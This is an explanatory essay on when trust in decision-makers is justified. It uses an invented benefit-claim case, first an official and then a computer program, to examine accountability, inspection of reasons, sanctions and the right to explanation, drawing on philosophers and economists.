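# Why trust in a decision-maker depends on accountability and on being able to inspect their reasoning

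## What the claim says and what its terms mean

People often have to accept decisions they cannot check. A patient cannot repeat the surgeon's training, and a defendant cannot reread everything the judge has read. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration have long asked when it is reasonable to trust those who make such decisions. One common answer is that the decision-maker must answer to someone who can impose consequences, and that other people must be able to examine how the decision was made. On this view, trust is unjustified without both conditions, even if the decisions turn out well. The same question now arises about software, because public bodies and companies use it for decisions that officials and professionals used to make.

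### The benefit case

An invented case will help explain the terms. Joan Pardoe, a former care worker with a damaged spine, applies for a disability benefit for people who cannot reliably walk fifty metres. She sends in a form, a letter from her doctor and a physiotherapist's report. An official named Keane refuses the claim. The only reason he gives in his letter is that the physiotherapist saw her walk sixty metres. He does not mention that she did it once, with a stick, and then had to lie down.

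A year later the department replaces Keane with a computer program. Joan applies again with the same papers, the program scores her file below the threshold, and the department sends her a refusal with the same wording as Keane's. She cannot tell from either letter whether the decision was right. She knows how her back affects her, but not how the rules weigh a single walk against a bad week, or how the department treated other people with similar papers.

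### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Joan relies on the department in both versions of the benefit case. To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will perform as needed, as one relies on a bridge, and Joan has arranged her rent around the date of the decision. She could do this without trusting anyone. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance by what the person counts on. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine rather than his good will. A person who trusts counts on good will, and so can be betrayed. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves,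 customers may keep buying there because they expect fear of the security guards to deter other poisoners.

Baier added a second element, discretion. To trust others is to let them take care of something one values, with some freedom to judge how. That freedom makes harm easy to hide, since a surgeon or a plumber who acts carelessly or maliciously can pass the result off as honest judgement. Keane has this freedom when he weighs one walk against the rest of the report. If he refused the claim because he was behind on his weekly quota, his letter could look the same.

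Good will may be the wrong thing to look for in an official. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, reports the objection that people trust strangers without assuming they have good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Two of the accounts it describes fit Keane better. For Margaret Urban Walker, trusting people means expecting them to act as they should, whether out of kindness, pride in the job or fear of a penalty. For Katherine Hawley, it means relying on them to meet a commitment they have. Joan doesn't have to think Keane wishes her well, only that he has a duty to read the whole file and will do it. These accounts differ on motive but keep Baier's way of telling trust from mere reliance, which is that someone who trusts a decision-maker can be let down and not just mistaken.

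An alarm clock that fails to ring has not betrayed anyone. Philosophers dispute whether a program is more like the clock or more like Keane, but the department that installed it is unlike either. Baier allowed for trust in "artificial" persons such as firms and nations, so on her account the department can let Joan down even if its software cannot.

Joan has nowhere else to apply, so we should not infer from her second application that she trusts the department. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) pointed out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that what people do when they cannot opt out is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.

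Trust also differs from trustworthiness, because trust is an attitude towards another person and trustworthiness is a property that person may have whether or not anyone notices. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a briefing for a business audience, list honesty, competence and reliability as the indispensable standards of trustworthiness. Either can exist without the other. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them of billions of dollars. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* pairs his case with that of some parents in Germany and Britain who mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. She concludes that we should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, and that a campaign for more trust as such would be foolish.

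This is why opinion polls are of little help here. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cited, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Those answers describe attitudes to whole professions, but a patient choosing a surgeon needs to know about that particular surgeon. This is hard to find out, for a reason O'Neill considered fundamental: untrustworthy people fail unless they hide that they are untrustworthy.

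The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that the trusted person is trustworthy. Joan might have excellent evidence in Keane's favour and still be wrong about him, or she might trust a conscientious official for no reason at all. The claim that trust requires accountability and inspection is mainly about justification. Its defenders can admit that an official whom nobody may question could be honest and competent, but they deny that the people who depend on him have adequate grounds to think so.

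### Accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Its roots go back to 1085, when William I had landholders in England count what they owned and report it to him. Today, rulers answer to the ruled instead. The word can also now mean almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a deliberately narrow definition that could be used to establish whether a given official is subject to accountability. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

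A forum is whoever the actor has to answer to. It may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor the job. Account-giving usually has three stages. Suppose Joan, in the benefit case, appeals to a tribunal. Keane first has to inform the tribunal by handing over the file and explaining his refusal. The second stage is debate, where a tribunal member asks him why he left out the stick. Finally, the tribunal judges that he misapplied the rule. It may then overturn his decision, and his manager may discipline him. Joan's appeal is an act of contestation, meaning a challenge to a decision before someone with the power to change it.

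Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens included it because he thought it distinguishes being called to account from supplying information without commitment. He required only the possibility, so a tribunal that approves of everything it examines is still a forum. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish yet often secure redress, and because a forum can reward as well as blame. The consequences don't have to come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste that only parliament can force a minister to correct.

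The dispute over the definition matters because people want two different things from accountability. One is answerability, which means giving reasons and answering questions about them. The other is sanction, a consequence that the decision-maker has reason to avoid. A theory of trust can be based mostly on either one.

Accountability can meet Bovens's conditions and still cover the wrong thing. Keane could have to give his manager a full account of how many files he closes each week, answer questions about it and face penalties, while nobody checks whether he decided Joan's file correctly. In her 2002 lectures, O'Neill made this point about public services by asking to whom officials are accountable, and for what.

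Publishing information falls short of accountability for a related reason. If the department put its rules, its refusal rates and the program's code on a website, Joan could look up how often her local office refuses claims, but she would still have nobody to question. Bovens treated open government as a prerequisite of accountability because it may give forums the information they need. But publication does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise the material or any official to respond, and O'Neill objects that readers who lack time or expertise cannot make sense of much of it. Bovens also excluded consultation, because accountability concerns what somebody has already done. If the department had asked disabled people for their views before it bought the program, it would have let them influence a policy in advance.

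### Three ways to inspect a decision

Inspection means any examination of how a decision came about. There are at least three ways to inspect a decision, and they yield different kinds of knowledge.

The most familiar way to inspect someone's reasoning is to ask for their reasons. Joan writes to Keane to ask about the refusal, and he replies that she walked sixty metres. This gives her his stated reasons. She wants to know his operative reasons, the considerations that actually produced the refusal. An explanation is faithful when the stated and operative reasons match, and Joan can't tell from the reply alone whether they do.

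She, or a tribunal on her behalf, might instead read the records. If the office's log shows that Keane had the file open for ninety seconds, he did not study a nine-page report. Records do not depend on his candour when asked. But he wrote some of them himself, perhaps with an appeal in mind, and the records contain only what somebody thought to write down.

The remaining method is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes. An examiner resubmits Joan's file with the sixty-metre walk removed and everything else the same. If the refusal stands, either the walk did not decide the matter or something else in the file would have been enough without it. The examiner can also change her age, her postcode or her doctor's name. This method does not rely on anyone's account of the decision and can expose a factor that no letter mentions, though it cannot show whether that factor should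 have counted.

The best method depends a good deal on who or what made the decision. Testing with altered files is easier with the program, since someone with access can run thousands through it in an afternoon. Keane would recognise the second copy of Joan's file, so an inspector would have to disguise test files as real ones or compare his past decisions on similar claims. Asking for reasons works better with Keane, because he can at least try to recall what he was thinking, whereas a program's account of its own scoring may have nothing to do with how it produced the score.

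Inspection and accountability overlap, since the first two of Bovens's stages involve asking for reasons and reading records, but either can occur without the other. A newspaper that obtained the program could test it thoroughly but have no power to make anyone respond. A tribunal might call Keane to account based on his own letter alone.

### Four readings of the claim

With the terms in place, the sentence "trust depends on accountability and inspection" turns out to have at least four meanings.

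The motive claim is that decision-makers who expect questions and consequences have a reason to act well, and so become more worthy of trust. The evidence claim is that accountability and inspection give the person who trusts grounds for telling good decision-makers from bad ones. O'Neill's 2009 lecture names these as the two main ways accountability works. For example, a company's managers know that a qualified audit will hurt them, and investors who could never check the books themselves can look for a clean one. O'Neill warned that evidence useful for holding someone to account may not be the evidence outsiders need, and in the benefit case one effect could occur without the other. A confidential audit might frighten Keane into reading every page but give Joan no new evidence. A researcher who secretly sampled Keane's old decisions and published the results would inform Joan without having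 given Keane any reason to take care.

The entitlement claim is that the department owes Joan reasons and a hearing because the decision is about her life. It would owe her these even if Keane were right about her and the hearing changed nothing, so a study showing that explanations fail to improve decisions would not be evidence against the claim. Strictly, the claim is about how the department may treat her. It becomes a claim about trust only if we add the premise that nobody should have to trust a body that withholds what it owes.

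The last is the constitutive claim, that accountability is part of what trust is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views that point this way. For Richard Holton, trusting people involves treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed by them. Walker, building on Holton, emphasises that trusting people means holding them responsible. If so, nobody could trust a being that nobody could hold responsible. The same entry also notes an apparently opposing idea, that beyond some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. The two ideas are compatible, since one can expect Keane to answer for a decision afterwards without monitoring him while he makes it. Holding someone responsible also requires much less than Bovens's relationship, because Joan can do it by resenting Keane, without a forum or any power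 over him.

Baier proposed that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each party learning what the other relies on in them, such as love or fear. This makes openness to a kind of inspection a condition of good trust, but what is inspected is the motives that hold the relationship together, not the reasoning behind a decision. She also doubted that people should inspect these motives before some distrust had arisen, because doing so might destroy trust that had been healthy.

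If trust is justified only where there is accountability and inspection, anyone defending the motive or evidence claim has to show that nothing else could supply the motive or the evidence. But professional pride might keep Keane careful, and years of sound decisions might give Joan enough evidence about him. The entitlement and constitutive claims are not open to this objection, because a good record cannot replace a hearing that the department owes, or something that is part of the idea of trust.

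Five positions divide over these claims:

- Those who rest trust on sanctions accept the motive claim, together with as much of the evidence claim as says that the truster must know the sanctions are real, and have no need of the other two.
- Those who rest it on reasons that people can question accept the evidence and entitlement claims, and deny that a motive supplied by fear is enough.
- Those who rest it on a good record deny that the evidence has to come from accountability or from any look into the reasoning.
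- Critics of scrutiny deny the motive claim for the forms of scrutiny that distort the work, and reverse the constitutive claim, so that close watching takes the place of trust.
- Those who hold that no machine can be accountable or trusted accept the constitutive claim, and conclude that Joan can rely on the program but can trust only the people behind it.

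## Trust that rests on sanctions

Keane decides Joan's claim in an afternoon and will probably never meet her. She knows nothing about his character, but she may know that he has a salary, a pension and a reputation among his colleagues, and that he could lose some of these by mishandling her file. People who rest trust on sanctions think this can be enough for her to trust him. Their view is attractive because Joan only has to know roughly what he stands to lose and how likely he is to lose it, without having to judge his character or learn to weigh a physiotherapist's report.

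### Interests and institutions

The political theorist Russell Hardin gave the best-known account of trust based on interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he wrote that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously in the matter at hand, since you want our relationship to continue (passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records). Hardin called this encapsulated interest because your interests come to include mine. Suppose a mechanic has serviced Joan's car for ten years and hopes to service it for ten more. He wants to keep her custom, so up to a point what is bad for her is bad for him, even without the threat of a fine or a lawsuit.

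Keane has no such relationship with Joan. Hardin (2004) connected this difference to the size of a society. In a small, close group, people punish those who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so self-interest reinforces whatever moral commitment they already have. Where most people are strangers, their dealings are likely to need some regulation. An appeal tribunal can give Keane a reason to treat Joan well, roughly as the hope of repeat business does for the mechanic. Keane's motive is not quite encapsulated interest, because he values his job rather than his relationship with her, but he may act the same way.

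The framers of the American constitution faced this problem with rulers instead of clerks. James Madison, writing as Publius, argued in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788) that government, and controls on government, are necessary because people are not angels. A constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He thought that dependence on the people was the primary control, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", so he proposed setting office-holders against each other. If each has a personal stake in the powers of his own office, each has a reason to resist the others when they overreach, and rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives". Madison wanted this design to work even if many officials were bad, which did not require him to believe that all of them were.

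The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in a 1998 essay that such a design makes a society less suspicious. More trust creates more chances for betrayal, but if a society builds distrust deeply enough into its institutions, people can safely trust each other in daily life. When a charity requires two signatures on every cheque, its treasurer and chairman don't have to wonder about each other, because the rule doesn't single out anyone for suspicion. In the same way, the tribunal could allow Joan to be open with Keane about her good days as well as her bad ones.

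### How sure one has to be

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in the City of London, on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The manager arranged it by telex within minutes, without a contract or any paperwork. Coleman argued that the manager had to consider only what a gambler considers: how much he could win, how much he could lose, and the chance of winning.

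Let p be the probability that the other person performs, G the gain if they do and L the loss if they don't. For someone with no particular liking for or aversion to risk, trusting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

pG > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L / (G + L)

Coleman wrote the same condition as odds, p/(1 − p) > L/G. The threshold is very high when there is much to lose and little to gain. If Hambros expected to make £2,000 from the loan and the business it would bring, the manager needed to be 99% sure of repayment. It is hard to be that sure of anyone's character, but easier to be sure that a shipowner would lose too much by becoming known in London as someone who cheated Hambros. The manager was presumably counting partly on this.

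Joan has to apply to the department whether she trusts it or not, but if it sends her a refusal letter, she can choose to let the refusal stand or appeal. If the refusal is right, letting it stand saves her the expense and strain of a hopeless appeal. If it is wrong, she loses a benefit she would have won. Suppose we value the saving at 10 and the benefit at 90. The threshold is then 90/(10 + 90), so she should let the refusal stand only if she is more than 90% sure that it is right.

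Suppose that half of the department's officials are careless, and that careful officials' refusals are right 95% of the time and careless officials' 60%. A refusal from an unknown official is then right 77.5% of the time, and Joan should appeal. If sanctions made all the officials careful, the figure would be 95% and she could reasonably accept the letter, although she would know no more about Keane than before. The best argument for sanctions is that they can justify relying on complete strangers in this way. But they cannot raise the figure above 95%, because the remaining errors are honest mistakes by officials who are already careful.

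### When honesty pays

Coleman's threshold takes the probability p as given. The economist Harvey James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, complained that this does not explain where the probability comes from. Sanctions are one explanation.

Suppose Keane can earn a bonus of £1,000 by refusing difficult claims without reading them. Call this gain B. Let q be the probability that a review catches him and S the penalty if it does. Cheating brings him B and costs him qS on average, so honesty pays if

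qS > B

If losing his job would cost him £20,000 and he keeps the £1,000 bonus even when caught, he does better financially, on average, by being honest once q, the chance of being caught, exceeds 1,000/20,000, or 5%. If the department takes the bonus back, the break-even point falls to 4.8%.

James built a model of an employer and a worker in which the penalty is dismissal without pay, and added a term for how much the worker dislikes breaking a promise. We can do the same for Keane. If cheating would trouble his conscience as much as losing £600, the risk of being caught only has to outweigh the remaining £400, so a 2% chance of detection is enough. An official who would mind cheating more than losing £1,000 needs no reviewer. The argument therefore doesn't assume that everyone is dishonest, because the penalty only has to provide whatever deterrence conscience doesn't.

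The 5% figure is the chance of being caught, which is lower than the chance of being reviewed if reviewers miss some cheating. A department that reopens 10% of files and misses half of the cheating in them catches 5% of it, which is only just the break-even point. Keane's behaviour and Joan's confidence also depend on what each believes q to be, so a secret programme of reviews would have little effect on either. Field experiments can test whether real audits change behaviour.

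The department could save money by raising the penalty and checking less often. With a penalty of £1 million, it would need to catch only one cheat in a thousand. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, a paper on contracts in which one party cannot see how hard the other works, noted that an arbitrarily small chance of checking is sufficient if the check is perfectly accurate and the penalty can be high enough. But Keane doesn't have £1 million to lose. Reviews are also not perfectly accurate, so the penalty would ruin some careful officials by mistake.

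### Why sanctions need inspection

The department could avoid inspection by punishing officials whose decisions turn out badly, but outcomes depend on luck as well as care. Suppose a bad outcome means that a refused claimant is in hospital within the year. This happens after 40% of careless refusals and 20% of careful ones, since some people whose claims rightly failed become ill anyway. If half of the officials are careless, then out of 100 refusals, 20 are careless and end badly, and 10 are careful and end badly. A reviewer who knows only that the claimant ended up in hospital should put the chance of carelessness at 20 in 30, or 67%, so if she disciplines the official, there is a one in three chance that the official was careful.

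Now she opens the file. Suppose it shows a missed check, such as an unread medical report, in 80% of careless cases and 10% of careful ones, regardless of outcome. Among cases with a bad outcome, 16 of the 20 careless ones and 1 of the 10 careful ones then have a missed check. Finding one therefore raises the probability of carelessness from 67% to 94% (16 in 17). If the file shows no missed check, 4 careless cases and 9 careful ones remain, and the probability falls to 31%. The file can also reveal carelessness that did no harm, since a missed check puts the probability of carelessness at 86% even when the claimant stayed well.

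With better evidence, a smaller penalty can deter carelessness, and deterrence is fairer. The earlier condition, qS > B, assumed that careful officials are never punished. When they sometimes are, Keane compares his risk of punishment if he is careless with his risk if he is careful, so the penalty multiplied by the difference between those risks must exceed B. If skipping the checks saves him trouble worth £10 a file, the three obvious rules compare as follows.

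| The department punishes | Careless cases punished | Careful cases punished | Penalty needed to deter | Average cost to a careful official per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bad outcome | 40% | 20% | £50 | £10.00 |
| Every missed check | 80% | 10% | £14.29 | £1.43 |
| A missed check followed by a bad outcome | 32% | 2% | £33.33 | £0.67 |

The last rule requires the department to open files only after something has gone wrong, and it still burdens careful officials less than either of the others.

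Holmstrom proved a general result of this kind, which economists call the informativeness principle. In his model an employer sees the result of someone's work but not the effort behind it. The worker dislikes risk, and pay that depends on results exposes him to luck. Holmstrom asked when it would help to base pay on some further signal as well. His answer was that a signal is valuable if and only if it tells the employer something about the worker's conduct that the result does not already tell her. Write x for the result, y for the signal and e for effort. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts,

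f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x)

because then, once we know the result, the signal has the same distribution however hard the person worked. Keane's missed checks are valuable because they turn up in 80% of careless cases and 10% of careful ones whatever the outcome. The colour of his ink would be worthless. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gave the example of burglary insurance. Good locks make a break-in less likely but, let us assume, don't affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should then charge the customer a fixed sum for any break-in and cover the rest, since the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the locks.

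Even a poor signal can be worth using. In the 1979 model, casual supervision can benefit both sides because the employer can provide the same incentive while making the worker's pay depend less on luck. Checks made at random, or only after a bad result, are also informative.

The result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect, and it doesn't establish how much a given signal is worth. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, described a setting in which whether a contract should use a signal depends on the severity of the control problem as well as on how informative the signal is. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk, or when everyone can work out afterwards exactly how his action led to the result. Sanctions therefore need inspection when results are a poor guide to conduct and the person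 facing the penalties dislikes risk, but not in every case. Decisions like Joan's are an especially clear case of that need, because there may be no visible bad outcome when a wrongly refused claimant doesn't appeal.

It is also a limited kind of inspection, since the reviewer has read Keane's records but hasn't asked him for his reasons. If deterrence is all we care about, his reasons matter only as further evidence of what he did.

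### Removing bad decision-makers

Besides changing how officials behave, sanctions can change who the officials are. Suppose that nobody in Keane's office responds to incentives, so the careless stay careless whatever the penalty. Each year the department reviews one refusal by each official, dismisses those whose decision had both a bad outcome and a missed check, and hires replacements from a population that is half careless. It dismisses 32% of careless officials each year and 2% of careful ones. The careless share of the office falls from 50% to about 43% after the first year and settles near 6%. Inspection improves selection for the same reason that it improves deterrence. If the department dismissed people for bad outcomes alone, it would keep dismissing careful officials who had been unlucky, and the careless share would settle at one third.

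Public choice theory, a tradition in economics, leaves no room for selection of this sort. Its practitioners like to quote David Hume's maxim that in designing a constitution we should suppose every man a knave, and if everyone is a knave there is nobody better to select. The economist Geoffrey Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, objected that people differ. In laboratory experiments on cooperation, between a third and a half of the participants cooperate even when they would earn more by not doing so. Elections might then work partly by finding candidates with a sense of duty, rather than by giving selfish candidates a reason to behave. Brennan also saw that this is difficult, because positions of power attract the people who would exploit them, and such people have every reason to pretend to be public-spirited. This is a serious problem for interviews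 and election campaigns, but less serious when people are dismissed on their record, because how well they interviewed no longer matters.

Deterrence and selection can interfere with each other, though. If a strong penalty frightens every careless official into reading the files, everyone's records look alike, and the department can no longer tell who would be careful without the penalty. Decisions stay good while the reviews continue, but may worsen unexpectedly once they stop.

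Both mechanisms also raise the question in Brennan's title, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, or who guards the guardians. The reviewer has her own reasons to cut corners, and if she needs a reviewer too, the chain never ends. Madison's rivals can avoid this problem by watching each other. The department has an interest in showing that the tribunal overturns sound decisions, and the tribunal in showing that it catches bad ones. This fails if the two are more comfortable leaving each other alone.

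### Is this trust at all?

Many philosophers would call what we have described reliance, not trust. Baier's shoppers, who keep buying food because the guards frighten off poisoners, do not trust the people around them, and Joan's confidence in Keane's fear of dismissal looks much the same. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust observes that we would not need to trust others if we could guarantee that they would do what we want. James defines the terms so that a worker who does the job under monitoring does not count as trustworthy, because nobody has placed trust in him. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Henry Farrell reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's charge that trust of Hardin's kind is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell considers this a considerable over-simplification.

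Sanctions like these guarantee very little. With a 5% chance of detection, Keane would get away with cheating nineteen times out of twenty, and Joan remains exposed to him each time. If he cheats, he lets her down, because he had a duty to read her file and she was counting on him to do it. This is enough for trust on Walker's account, which accepts fear of a penalty as a motive, but not on Baier's, because Joan is not counting on his good will.

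A defender of sanctions can also stop calling Joan's attitude "trust". Joan wants to know whether it is reasonable to accept the letter, and she can use the threshold to decide that whatever we call her attitude. I think this reply answers her question, but if fear of dismissal is her only reason to expect care from Keane, she has no reason to expect it where dismissal is not a risk.

### Where nobody is watching

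Brennan set out this more damaging objection with a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another. If he doesn't, both get nothing. If he does, the second player can honour that trust, which gives each of them 2, or exploit it, which gives the second player 3 and the first −1. A selfish second player exploits, so a sensible first player never trusts, and both miss the 2 they could have had. An expected penalty of more than 1 for exploiting would solve the problem, and so would an equally strong sense of guilt. If the players expect to meet again, the second player may also honour the trust to protect his reputation. But Brennan pointed out that some encounters will always be one-off, and in those only conscience can prevent exploitation.

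Watching part of a job can make the rest worse. The worker in Holmström's early model had one task. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later studied how people divide their effort among several. When one task is easy to measure and another is hard, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers measured branches' sales daily, and some branch managers met their targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In the benefit case, if a department punishes officials for slow work but never examines their refusals, the officials will rush those refusals.

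Defenders of sanctions can partly answer this by arguing that the possibility of review is enough to influence officials. If Keane cannot tell which files the reviewer will open, he has to treat every file as if she might open it, so checking 5% of them gives him reason to take care with the other 95%. Holmström's remedy for the problem of several tasks is to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to count, so that officials lose less by attending to the rest. Selecting officials who are careful by temperament also helps a little, since they stay careful when nobody is looking.

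Penalties cannot deter conduct that no review could detect. A reviewer can see from the log that Keane kept the physiotherapist's report open for twenty minutes, but not whether he gave proper weight to the stick and the lying down or had decided on a refusal before he reached that page. Much of what Joan needs from him is this kind of judgement. The program that replaced him poses a similar difficulty, because it has no job to lose and any penalty has to fall on the people who chose and run it.

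## Trust that rests on reasons people can question

A reviewer cannot see from Keane's log how he weighed the stick and the lying down, but somebody could ask him. People who base trust on reasons think Joan should be able to ask, and to dispute his answer in front of someone who can change the decision. They expect this to expose mistakes. They also think the department owes her reasons even when it has made no mistake, a claim that is harder to defend.

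### Why a correct decision still needs a reason

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, began with the ways people take part in decisions that affect them. A voter votes and a trader bargains, but someone who brings a case to a judge presents evidence and arguments. Nobody expects voters to defend their votes on general grounds, and a farmer who swaps potatoes for onions need only say that he had too many potatoes. We expect more of a judge's decision because arguing is the only influence the parties have on it. If the judge can ignore argument, Fuller wrote, the whole proceeding is a farce. Applied to the benefit case, his reasoning has four steps:

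1. Joan is not asking for charity. She claims a right to the benefit, and anyone who claims a right asserts that there is some standard by which to test the claim.
2. The department lets her influence the decision only by sending evidence and arguments.
3. If the decision does not have to respond to evidence and arguments, that influence is worth nothing.
4. So the department must reach a decision that it can defend by the standard.

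This requires a decision to be rational, but not necessarily explained. A conscientious official who never explained his decisions could satisfy Fuller's test, although Joan couldn't tell him from an official who threw her papers away. The argument also applies only where an institution has promised a hearing. A judge at a livestock fair doesn't owe the farmers a chance to argue, and a department that awarded benefits by lottery wouldn't owe Joan one.

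The philosopher Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers a reason why Joan should have a say at all. It distinguishes two ways to get a man to take his foot off yours. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone a reason to want the pain to stop. Or you could demand that he move because it is your foot. When you make this demand, you assume that you have the authority to make it, and that he can recognise this authority and answer to you if he ignores it. Darwall argued that people who address each other in this way assume they have equal standing to make demands. The department demands things of Joan, such as her medical history, and thinks she has a duty to comply. If it treats her as answerable in this way, it cannot easily deny that it ever has to answer to her.

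Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, treated justification as the basic right from which others follow. People who impose a rule claim that it binds everyone subject to it. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), Forst argued that they can justify this claim only with reasons that those people could not reject on reciprocal and general grounds. Reciprocity forbids rule-makers to claim privileges that they deny to others or to assume that others share their values, and generality requires them to take into account the objections of everyone affected. Everyone subject to a rule may therefore demand this justification. Joan could ask the department to defend its rule as well as Keane's use of it, for example by asking whether officials with damaged backs would accept a rule that ignored their bad days.

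But a reason can justify a decision even if nobody acted on it. A department lawyer might read Joan's file a month later and find a good ground for the refusal that never occurred to Keane. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, calls this a mere justification. He thinks it is not enough, because people also need to know how officials reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it.

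### Who should explain what to whom

Lazar argues that people who can shape others' prospects, but whose own prospects those others cannot shape in return, threaten freedom and equality even when they do good. He concludes that they normally need good aims, proper procedures and authorisation from the people they have power over. He then argues that procedure and authorisation must be public, so that a reasonably competent citizen can determine whether officials have met both conditions. Citizens cannot determine this when officials are unable to explain their decisions.

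In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick a thousand litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Neither you nor any bystander can tell him from an impostor, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority, although it meant to.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people who face opaque institutions to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. He cannot have a say in the rules, adjust his behaviour to them or contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy". On her account, people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and does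 not impose too great a burden. Self-advocacy is important enough to ground such a right where people cannot avoid an institution and its officials have power and knowledge that outsiders lack, as in Joan's department.

The cost condition is the hardest to meet. A simple explanation may be too crude for Joan to use, while a detailed one may be expensive to produce and impossible for her to follow. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers explain the general rules and their main reasons for them, and that claimants have free experts to help them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. Vredenburgh doesn't require officials to explain their private motives, but she does insist on an appeals process, because an explanation cannot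 overturn a decision by itself.

The two accounts differ on who should receive the explanation. Suppose the department had a good reason for secrecy, and explained its program to a parliamentary committee behind closed doors but told Joan nothing. This might satisfy Lazar, who thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and that its representatives can sometimes receive them on its behalf. It would not satisfy Vredenburgh, because Joan still could not correct a mistake. Now suppose Joan received a full explanation but nobody else could learn how the department decides claims. She could appeal, but Lazar would object that everyone else could no longer check how officials use power in their name. Darwall's argument supports Joan's complaint most directly, while Forst's also covers her fellow citizens, who live under the same rule.

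### How questioning finds mistakes

Joan knows that the physiotherapist saw her on a good morning and that she spent the next three days in bed. Keane doesn't know this, but he knows how the department applies the fifty-metre rule. Until he gives a reason, Joan has to guess which facts about her back to send him. Once he writes that she walked sixty metres, she can reply that she could not have done it again that week.

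The reason is useful to her even before she replies, because it helps her decide whether to appeal. On the figures used earlier, an unknown official's refusals are right 77.5% of the time, which is below her 90% threshold, so she should appeal against any unexplained refusal. Suppose the department now explains every refusal, and claimants can spot a mistake in the explanation for 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. (A right refusal can come with a bad reason if there was also a good one.)

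| Out of 400 refusals | Right | Wrong | Chance that the refusal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant spots a mistake in the reason | 31 | 72 | 30% |
| Claimant spots no mistake | 279 | 18 | 94% |
| All refusals | 310 | 90 | 77.5% |

Only the 103 claimants who spot a mistake should now appeal. The other 297 can reasonably accept the letter, although they know nothing about the official's character or whether he fears dismissal. The best answer to the complaint that reasons are only a courtesy is that they can justify relying on a decision, because the recipient can test them.

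The benefit depends on the 80% figure, which falls if officials learn to write letters that nobody can fault, or give reasons they made up afterwards. A sound-looking letter is then weaker evidence. The figure also falls when claimants don't understand what they read. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination over his son's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information but no lawyer in the family would not have known they had anything to complain about.

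### Reasons as commitments

Keane wrote that Joan was refused "because she walked sixty metres", which has implications for everyone else who has walked that distance. "Refused" alone would have applied only to Joan. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one takes on at least a provisional commitment to decide other cases in the same way.

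Suppose a month later Keane awards the benefit to a man named Doyle, who walked seventy metres with a frame. Joan's adviser shows both decisions to the tribunal. Keane can admit he was wrong about Joan or wrong about Doyle, or point to a relevant difference between them. He says that Doyle could not have repeated the walk the same day. That reason commits him to the rule that a walk counts only if the claimant could repeat it, and Joan had to lie down after hers. Unless he can show that she could have repeated it, her walk does not count either, and he has lost his only ground for refusing her.

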